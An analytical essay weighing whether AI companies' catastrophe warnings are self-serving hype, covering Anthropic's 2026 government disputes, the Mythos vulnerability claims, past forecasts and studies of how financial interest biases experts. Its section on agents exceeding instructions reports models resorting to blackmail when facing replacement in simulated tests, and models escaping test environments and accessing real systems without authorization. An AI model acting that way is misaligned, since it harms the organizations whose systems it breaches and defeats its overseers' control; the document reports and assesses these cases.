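Warnings do not appear to have been a reliable way to obtain favorable rules in 2026. Anthropic said in its prospectus that its public positions had attracted "criticism from influential political figures" and could bring investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It added that it expected to keep speaking out. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so this is better evidence that such harm was plausible than that it had already happened. The troubles that did occur had various causes, and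 only some had much to do with warnings.

The first was a dispute with the military. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to give the military unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Nolan. Mathews (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* that the dispute divided the company's investors. Anthropic suffered here for restricting a customer, which is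 part of its approach to safety but different from warning about extinction.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the arrangement behind such orders as licensing in practice. This version took a leading developer's best products off the market, although critics had long predicted that licensing would protect the leading developers. Four days after the order, Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that investors now had to consider the government's power to shut the company down.

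Anthropic's warnings may have contributed to that order, since its April announcement about Mythos gave officials a reason to worry about who could use its models. But officials who tested such a model would have worried anyway. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Since the government restricted both companies, their models' abilities probably mattered more than anything Amodei had said about them.

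Safety incidents explain the next two investigations much better than warnings do. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the same two companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its August 2026 rate.

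The companies told the public about these escapes themselves, so their candor did do them some harm. But a company that only wanted to seem powerful could predict a catastrophe without admitting to a particular break-in.

Opponents also used the warnings against the share sale, without success. Sacks said it "must be paused" until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks in the prospectus needed more scrutiny before they spread through public markets, DMNews reported.

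These setbacks don't refute the hype charge, because a marketing strategy can fail. But they make it harder to argue that warnings have won Anthropic the government's favor. Anyone defending the capture theory now has to explain why the company kept issuing warnings after February, when it could see how the administration was treating it. Anthropic may have sincerely believed the warnings, or it may have expected money from investors and customers to outweigh whatever the government did. The share sale doesn't rule out the second explanation.

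### Whether extinction crowds out other concerns

The distraction version of the charge depends on attention rather than money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into supposed effects, such as more hype and investment and more influence for technology executives, then examines whether talk of existential risk causes the main ones. The argument usually lacks evidence that it does. For example, executives might dominate the debate because they run the companies being debated.

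Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterward. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present effects on society, or its benefits, then rated how much various risks concerned them.

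Reading the catastrophic headlines raised participants' concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the idea that fear of extinction crowds out other worries, since the samples were large enough that a big reduction in that concern would probably have shown up. Participants in general worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

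This is good evidence about what the public worries about, but the critics' main complaint is about legislatures. A committee can hold only so many hearings and must choose among problems, while someone filling in a survey can express strong concern about ten of them. Reading a few headlines in one sitting is also very different from following years of news coverage. To test the claim about lawmakers, researchers would have to measure hearings, staff time and bills on present harms before and after catastrophic risk became prominent, and compare states where it did with states where it didn't.

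In 2024 Colorado passed a law that required AI developers to guard against discrimination by their systems, which is the kind of present harm that critics want lawmakers to address. The state repealed the law before it took effect and adopted a weaker one, while laws on catastrophic risk survived in California and New York. Akerman's account of the repeal involves steady pressure from industry, the governor's own doubts and a lawsuit by xAI that the federal government joined. The companies could attack the discrimination law directly, so they did not need to distract lawmakers with talk of extinction, though the contrast between the states may look like the result of distraction.

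## Which past warnings proved right and which did not

A company can profit from its warnings and still be right, so checking how a speaker's earlier warnings turned out is a more direct test of credibility than asking what the speaker stood to gain. This test works only if the warnings were specific enough to be proved wrong. Outsiders can test a claim that a particular model finds serious flaws in web browsers, but nobody can refute the claim that AI could be misused. Many warnings also combine a claim about what a model can do with a claim about the harm that will follow, and one can be right when the other is wrong.

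### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs, but withheld the full version. Synced (2019) called this unusual and attributed it partly to OpenAI's fear that people would use the model to produce fake news. OpenAI released small versions first and larger ones over the following months. In August, OpenAI (2019) said it could still change its plan to release the largest version if people used the second-largest maliciously.

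Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had released a similar model in stages, so he wasn't opposed to caution.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model that November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners had confirmed that misuse was possible. People in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. But OpenAI had found little beyond some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing. It conceded that it couldn't know about every threat.

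Holding back the largest model doesn't explain why so little happened. The second-largest had been public since August and scored 6.72 in the same survey, so a propagandist had little reason to wait. OpenAI was right about what GPT-2 could do but wrong to expect that people would soon do much harm with it. In May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers using generative models on an industrial scale, so OpenAI was right about the general direction. But that was seven years later and involved far stronger models, so it doesn't make the warning about GPT-2 correct.

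In OpenAI's defense, the release was partly a rehearsal. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. He also co-wrote the company's report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). GPT-2 should therefore count when judging Clark's record as well as OpenAI's.

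### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, 2026. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quotes the company as writing that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Altman's "fear-based marketing" remark was about Anthropic's motives, while Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the evidence. She pointed out that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rate (how often the model reports a flaw that isn't one). She also thought withholding the model made it harder for independent experts to check the claims. Tom's Hardware called the announcement a sales pitch because its claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on only 198 manual reviews. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*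 likened the announcement to "a highlight reel of spectacular successes".

These objections were fair in April, but by the end of May most had at least partial answers. The first came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that had been giving the same hacking tests to successive models. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that Mythos solved 73 percent of its expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But no one was defending the simulated network, and AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one.

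Some skeptics accept results like these but think Mythos only continued an existing trend. AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, but AISI didn't know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

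Software projects had more varied experiences. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found in its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two Firefox versions earlier. Khlaaf wanted this kind of comparison, although the older model was also Anthropic's and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla also said it hadn't seen any bugs "that couldn’t have been found by an elite human researcher".

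Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, was much less impressed. Curl is a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, and he writes about it on the blog that includes *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). Mythos searched about 178,000 lines of curl's code and reported five "confirmed" security flaws. Stenberg's team decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a security flaw of low severity. He concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing", since other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl.

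Those fixes had also removed the easier bugs before Mythos searched the code, so curl was a hard test. Stenberg wasn't skeptical about AI in general. He wrote that all modern models are good at finding flaws, and that people using them were sending him detailed reports at four to five times the 2024 rate. He objected that Anthropic had presented this ability as special to Mythos when many models shared it.

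Anthropic published a false-positive rate for Mythos in May. *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the program that gave selected organizations access to the model, covers 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, judged 90.6 percent of them to be real.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, doubted that figure in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Nearly five months into the program, Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. But a project can take months to fix a flaw, and most of the 2,736 entries were still unresolved. Withdrawn findings made up 9 percent of the ledger, about what one would expect if 91 percent were real, though that share could grow as projects work through the rest.

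Garrity's criticism is better supported on severity. In April, reviewers had agreed with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of those 198 cases. In the larger May sample, they confirmed only 62.4 percent of the flaws as high or critical. Among flaws with both ratings in the later ledger, the model rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. These figures measure slightly different things, but the critics were right to distrust the small sample. Anthropic's main claim about Mythos has held up well, but its claim about the severity of the flaws was too strong.

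### The attacks that Anthropic feared

Anthropic also warned that attackers with such tools could hijack systems, disrupt operations and steal data, but there is less evidence for this. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck traced 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Only one of the 14 came from Glasswing. Garrity called the impact "real but modest".

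That is a poor test of the warning, because the sample is mainly flaws that researchers found and reported for fixing, while Anthropic was worried about flaws that criminals find first. CyberScoop also pointed out that Glasswing and its main rivals started in April and May, so they ran for only part of the period.

Google's figures cover two more months and are less reassuring. Attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about 210, two-thirds more than the year before. Google found that hackers were getting better at using AI to study published fixes and attack anyone who hadn't installed them, but it didn't see a flood of attacks on unknown flaws. In October, *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto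 HFS* (Paganini, 2026) reported that attackers had exploited a flaw after Mythos helped researchers discover it.

By late 2026 attacks had increased, but by much less than the April headlines suggested. One reason may be that Anthropic kept Mythos from most people while its partners repaired their software. A warning can look like a false alarm when the precautions it prompts work, but nobody can know how many attacks there would have been if Mythos had been on open sale.

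It is easier to check Anthropic's May forecast that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos. By October, *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) described a "cascade" of similar advances, including some from OpenAI and from open models. Anthropic was broadly right, but the prediction wasn't bold, since AISI had also noticed GPT-5.5's unusual strength in May.

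### Agents that exceed their instructions

In May 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included the company's first detailed assessment of how its models might act against people's intentions. In simulated offices, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96 percent of test scenarios, usually when it faced replacement or conflicting goals. The Jerusalem Post reported that other companies' models behaved similarly and often disobeyed explicit instructions.

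These results were easy to dismiss as staged because researchers had written the scenarios to provoke bad behavior. Quanta Magazine made this kind of complaint about OpenAI's GPT-4 card, which left out the human prompting behind an alarming story.

The incidents of 2026 involved real computers. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It found that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later described that behavior as severe.

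Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two failings in the models. The models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic says it had described both failings in earlier system cards. Anthropic is assessing its own record here, but the cards are public and dated, so anyone can check the claim.

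The three cases from Anthropic's review are an unclear test of disobedience, because Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm left the connection open. One model stopped when it worked out that it had strayed outside the exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* includes the statement "The cause was not a model deciding to break out." A connection left open by mistake can't explain the other two incidents, since OpenAI's models got out of a sealed environment through a flaw nobody knew about, and AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. All of these tests ran without the safeguards that come with public models, so they are weak evidence about how the products behave.

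Axios noted that both companies' models had apparently kept working on their assigned tests and hadn't pursued goals of their own. The warning that agents would do harmful things nobody had authorized was correct. Simulations support the more frightening warning, that a model would turn on people to save itself, but these incidents do not. They look much more like the 2016 case of the burning boat, in which a program raised its score in a way nobody had wanted.

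### What skeptics predicted

Skeptics have made checkable predictions too. In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that when someone pushes a table, the object on it moves too. He thought that no text explains anything so obvious, and that even a "GPT-5000" would fail. By early 2023 OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly. This counts against the example he chose, but his wider argument that language models lack a reliable picture of the physical world may still be right.

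The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on one of his exams in January 2023 and bet that no AI would earn A's on five of six such exams by early 2029. In March 2023 he gave GPT-4 an A on the same exam.

Gary Marcus was right to doubt Elon Musk's 2024 prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million that it wouldn't be, but Musk didn't accept.

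Geoffrey Hinton made a similar mistake in 2016. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Five years later, hospitals were struggling to hire enough radiologists. Hinton has since said he meant only the reading of scans, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

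LeCun and Caplan underestimated what language models would soon be able to do, while Hinton and Musk overestimated how soon machines would match people at a whole job or at everything. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that organizations are slow to hand work to machines explains Hinton's error quite well and is a reason to discount confident dates from either camp.

A critic could build a one-sided record from GPT-2, the radiologists and Musk, and a defender could build one from Mythos, the 2026 incidents and LeCun's table. Famous predictions are also a bad sample because people remember the embarrassing ones. A fair test would first list every danger that a company named in its system cards over several years, and only then check the outcomes. It would do the same with the predictions of a group of skeptics.

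Some warnings would be hard to classify as right or wrong. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it added safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons. If no such attack ever happens, the danger may have been imaginary, or the safeguards may have worked.

### Why nobody can score extinction forecasts

In April 2026 Casey Newton of Platformer, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that Mythos showed the chief executives "were being honest" when they warned of new risks from AI. Mythos did show that Anthropic could judge what its own model could do, which is a good reason to take the company seriously when it next describes a near-term ability. But a forecast of extinction also depends on whether people will lose control of much stronger systems and whether they could recover, and nobody has a track record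 on either question.

Waiting won't do much to show whether warnings of extinction are right. If Evan Hubinger is right that the chance of AI-driven extinction within ten years is a little over 10 percent, the most likely result is still that humanity survives, and people will then say he was wrong. Extinction would leave nobody to confirm his warning. Forecasters can be scored on intermediate steps, such as whether models will resist shutdown outside a test by a certain date, but only if they commit to predictions in advance.

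In 2017, Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world before 2030. Yudkowsky couldn't have collected his winnings after the end of the world, so Caplan paid him $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 2030. Caplan may well win, but people in 2030 would learn very little from that about their chances of reaching 2040.

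## How much a speaker's interest should change belief in a warning

Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, so people tend to judge the forecaster, often starting with who pays the forecaster's salary. Logic textbooks discourage this as a circumstantial ad hominem, which Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* describes as alleging that self-interest or dogmatic bias lies behind an opponent's position. Both the hype charge and the counter-charge often take this form.

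Whether it is a mistake to discount an argument because of the speaker's interest depends on whether listeners can check the argument themselves. Anyone can check Yann LeCun's formula for accumulating errors and ask whether models really never recover from a mistake, and the answer doesn't depend on what Meta paid him. Palomar College's *Ad Hominem* explains why the payment still seems to matter. People are rightly wary of conflicts of interest in judges and politicians, who make decisions for them, but someone who offers an argument leaves the decision to the listener.

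*It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton 1993) analyzes a more sweeping attack, in which one side claims that the other's personal situation makes it inappropriate for them to take a certain view. Critics attack Dario Amodei this way when they say that someone who builds AI has no right to warn about it. Their complaint has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, even if it is a fair criticism of him.

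Outsiders can't check much of what people say about AI risk, though. When anonymous employees report that unreleased models hid their reasoning, readers can't inspect the models. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent came with no calculation. Readers have to take such statements on trust, so the speaker's reliability matters, and a financial interest can reduce it.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a novice who must choose between two experts but can't judge their subject. The novice can look at how well each expert answers the other's objections, what other experts think, and each one's track record and interests. If there is excellent evidence that one expert is biased, none that the other is, and nothing else to go on, Goldman thinks the novice should trust the unbiased one more. But this rule helps little in choosing between Amodei and Jensen Huang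 of Nvidia, because both have a great deal at stake.

### A worked example

Probability theory gives a way to work out how much an interest should matter. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some catastrophic risk is real, and then hears a warning from an expert with nothing to gain. The listener believes that such an expert would give the warning with probability 0.8 if the risk were real and 0.2 if it weren't. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the risk is real. Here it is 4. By Bayes' rule, the listener then multiplies:

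odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, or about 31 percent.

Suppose the speaker gains by warning, and so would warn with probability 0.9 if the risk were real and 0.7 if it weren't. In 1,000 cases like this, the risk would be real in 100, and the speaker would warn in 90 of them. The speaker would also give 630 false warnings in the other 900. Only 90 of the 720 warnings would be true, so hearing one should raise the listener's belief from 10 percent to 12.5 percent.

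| Invented speaker | Chance of warning if the risk is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief rises from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| Gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.7 | about 1.3 | 12.5% |
| Pays a price for warning | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 53% |

A warning from an interested speaker is weak evidence that the risk is real. As the speaker's interest grows, the chance of a warning when the danger is real gets closer to the chance when it isn't, and if the two are equal, a warning changes nothing. A warning lowers belief only if the speaker is less likely to warn when the danger is real. That could happen if a company that thought its product might kill everyone kept quiet for fear of a ban, while a company with a harmless product talked about doom for the publicity. If the chance of a warning were 0.3 when the danger is real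 and 0.6 when it isn't, a warning would lower belief in the danger from 10 percent to about 5. Anyone who treats Anthropic's warnings as a sign that AI is safe needs evidence that companies behave this way, and showing that Anthropic profits from warnings isn't enough.

Disagreement about the hype charge is mostly about the 0.7, the chance that an interested speaker would warn even if there were nothing to fear. David Sacks would presumably put it near 0.9, which would make the warning worthless as evidence. Meta's habit of playing down the danger is a reason to put the figure lower, but a weak one, because Meta had its own reasons to fear regulation.

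The discount should be smaller for claims that outsiders can check, such as reports of the flaws that Mythos found in Firefox, because a company that made them up would risk getting caught. If the chance that a company would make such a claim is 0.9 when it is true and 0.1 when it is false, hearing the claim would raise belief from 10 percent to 50.

Of the warnings in the table, one that requires a sacrifice, such as resigning, raises belief the most, because few people would make that sacrifice if they saw no danger. But the 0.05 assumes that the speaker's fear depends on the facts. Someone who has been convinced for years that AI will kill everyone might make the same sacrifice whether or not the danger was real. If the chance of the warning were 0.5 with a real danger and 0.4 without one, it would raise belief only to about 12 percent, slightly less than a warning from an interested speaker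 would.

The same calculation applies to denials. Suppose a skeptic whose business would suffer from regulation would deny the risk with probability 0.9 if it weren't real and 0.7 if it were. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 divided by 0.9, or about 0.78, so the denial lowers belief in the risk from 10 percent to about 8 percent. A denial from a skeptic with no stake, whose probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, would lower it to below 3 percent.

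If a listener hears the interested warning and then the interested denial, the two cancel and belief returns to 10 percent. A listener who is suspicious only of the skeptic, and treats the person who warned as disinterested, ends up at 26 percent, while one who is suspicious only of the person who warned ends up at 3 percent. Both heard the same statements and started with the same belief, so the whole difference comes from discounting only one side.

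### Why colleagues add so little

When several people at one company give the same warning, multiplying by the ratio once for each speaker is correct only if the warnings are independent. This means that each speaker would have had a separate chance of noticing if there were nothing to fear. Ten independent warnings from interested speakers, each with a ratio of about 1.3, would raise belief from 10 percent to 58 percent.

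Goldman shows what goes wrong when they aren't. If X and Y both give a warning, the combined likelihood ratio is X's own ratio multiplied by

P(Y warns, given that X warns and the risk is real) ÷ P(Y warns, given that X warns and the risk isn't real)

He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If Y is a follower of X, both of these probabilities are 1, so Y's warning adds nothing to X's. The same is true if Y goes along with X only 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, but is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right. If the other nine people in the example were like this, belief would stay at 12.5 percent however many of them spoke.

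A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would sometimes have caught the first expert's mistake. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert can reach the conclusion by a separate route, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it ran its own hacking tests on Anthropic's Mythos. Or the second expert can start from the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and find that they fail. Anthropic's researchers may well do this with one another's work, but an outsider can rarely tell whether a colleague has tested an opinion or simply accepted it.

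Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that listeners could assume experts are independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often take their ideas from the same person. The AI founders who took their fear from the same few writers are not independent, and unpaid volunteers who had all read the same book wouldn't be either. The same problem affects skeptics. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run the same firm, so their shared view of AI should count for little more than one opinion.

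Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole research community is more serious than one person's financial interest, because it is harder for outsiders to see. Researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate how strong their evidence is, and a novice who asks another expert in the field for a second opinion will hear the same exaggeration.

### How strongly funding affects conclusions

Nobody appears to have measured how much owning shares in an AI company changes a person's forecast of catastrophe. Researchers in other fields have measured the funding effect, the tendency of sponsored research to favor its sponsor, and found that the effect varies widely in size.

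An extreme example comes from tobacco. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, and 29 of those had authors known to have taken tobacco money or joined in industry-sponsored activities. After allowing for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, they found that only a tie to the industry predicted that conclusion, multiplying its odds by 88.4. If an author without such ties had a 10 percent chance of finding passive smoking harmless, an author with them would have a chance of about 91 percent. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 16.4 to 476.5, but even the lowest figure would raise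 a 10 percent chance to about 65 percent.

Like these reviews, AI forecasts require an author to select and interpret a lot of mixed evidence. But the tobacco companies were paying people who said their product was safe, so the study fits the counter-charge better than the hype charge. A funding effect pushes experts toward whatever helps the sponsor. To use it to discount Anthropic's warnings, a critic first has to show that the warnings help Anthropic, and the evidence for that is mixed.

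The effect is much smaller in medical trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second. At the second ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent studies reached favorable conclusions, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

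Sloppy methods don't explain the difference, because the sponsored studies did as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who got which treatment. A sponsor can still bias the result of a well-run trial, for example by comparing its drug with a weak rival, though companies may also pay for trials of products that are likely to work. Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often than other studies' conclusions did, which is a good reason to read the data in a developer's system card before the company's summary of it.

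A trial has a control group and a fixed question, which limit how much an interested author can skew the result. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have neither, so the figures from trials probably understate the effect of interest on forecasts. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces*, studied documents in which medical experts give advice, which are closer to forecasts. Favorable recommendations were 1.26 times as common in documents with financial conflicts of interest. Surprisingly, this effect is no larger than the one in trials, but Nejstgaard and colleagues caution that other differences between the documents could have affected the estimate.

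They couldn't tell whether non-financial interests also matter, and those are the interests that academics on both sides of the AI debate mostly have. The one study they found on medical specialties covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines that a radiologist helped write were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but with so few guidelines this could be chance. A safety researcher who recommends more safety research is in much the same position as a radiologist who recommends screening.

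These effects would change the invented example by very different amounts. If an interest raised the chance of a false warning by about a third, as the medical figures might suggest, that chance would go from 0.2 to 0.27 and the likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to about 3. The warning would still raise belief from 10 percent to 25 percent. If instead an interest multiplied the odds of giving a warning by 88, as in the tobacco reviews, the speaker would warn almost regardless of the facts, and belief would rise only to 10.4 percent. So a listener who knows that Amodei or Huang has a stake also has to judge whether AI companies influence their experts as much as tobacco companies did or only as much as drug companies do.

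### Experts assigned to a side

Comparing sponsored with independent research can't show whether payment changes researchers' conclusions or companies pick researchers who already agree with them. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues separated these explanations with an experiment in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard tests in return for scoring sex offenders' files at $100 per file. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 108 of them came back three weeks later and met for about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defense. There was no real case, everybody scored the same files, and only four people guessed the truth.

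On the Psychopathy Checklist, where a score of 30 or more usually signals danger, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defense. When the researchers compared every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29 percent of pairs. Ordinary disagreement should produce a gap that large less than 3 percent of the time. The effect was smaller on the other test, the Static-99, which leaves less to the expert's judgment. At its largest, the effect was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80 percent of the defense experts.

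The lawyer had assigned the sides at random, so the experts' earlier opinions can't explain the gap. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert showed bias. Those who did probably weren't lying. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) report in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that the experts knew about this kind of bias but often had a "blind spot" about their own. Psychologists in public jobs suspected those in private practice of bias, and older experts suspected younger ones.

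This experiment is the best evidence for the milder version of the hype charge, in which interest shapes an honest belief. If a short talk and $400 can shift experts using a standard test, years of salary and shares could plausibly shift someone who is guessing at the chance of extinction. It is equally good evidence for the counter-charge. But the experiment also suggests that interest can't explain most of the widest disagreements. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent and LeCun puts it at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). An effect like the one Murrie measured is far too small to produce that gap, so most of it must come from something else.

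Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) randomly told 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany that the defense, the prosecution side or the court had hired them to assess a child's statement about sexual abuse. The hiring party made no significant difference to how credible they rated the statement. It did affect which evidence they emphasized, and a structured method for comparing hypotheses didn't correct this. Another study that Otzipka and Volbert review failed to produce any allegiance to the hiring party, while a third found it mainly in ambiguous cases. The danger from future AI is highly ambiguous, which is a reason to expect a stronger effect there.

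Experts' existing opinions can also affect whom they agree to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take death penalty cases only for the defense, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone. None would work only for the prosecution. Similarly, someone who joins Anthropic's safety team may have feared AI before receiving a salary there, but the salary could still strengthen that opinion.

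### Experts with less at stake

Experts disagree about AI catastrophe even if we exclude everyone who owns shares in an AI company or works for one. Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell both have academic posts, but only Bengio is alarmed. Counting the experts on each side would settle little unless they were reliable and had thought about the question independently. Goldman points out that he wouldn't side with creation scientists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

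*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarizes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5 percent and their average was 16.2 percent. But UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked more than 4,000 researchers in industry, academia and government an open question about what worried them most, and their answers suggested that existential threats were not their main concern.

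## How American trials handle experts with a stake in the outcome

A jury hears from a few experts, usually chosen and paid by the two sides, rather than from a whole field of researchers. Judges have complained about this for well over a century. Saks (2023) quotes a New York court that wrote in 1884 that such experts' views were bound to be "warped by a desire to promote the cause" they served. But Saks also warns about "sincere nonsense", which a whole field believes until somebody tests it. One example is a Norwich doctor's opinion at a seventeenth-century English witch trial.

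Until 1843, English courts generally barred people from testifying in cases where they stood to gain or lose money. Parliament then lifted most of the ban, and American legislatures did the same over the following decades. Since then, jurors have heard these witnesses and decided how much to believe. In federal courts today, an expert's stake in the outcome affects the weight of the testimony but hardly ever its admissibility.

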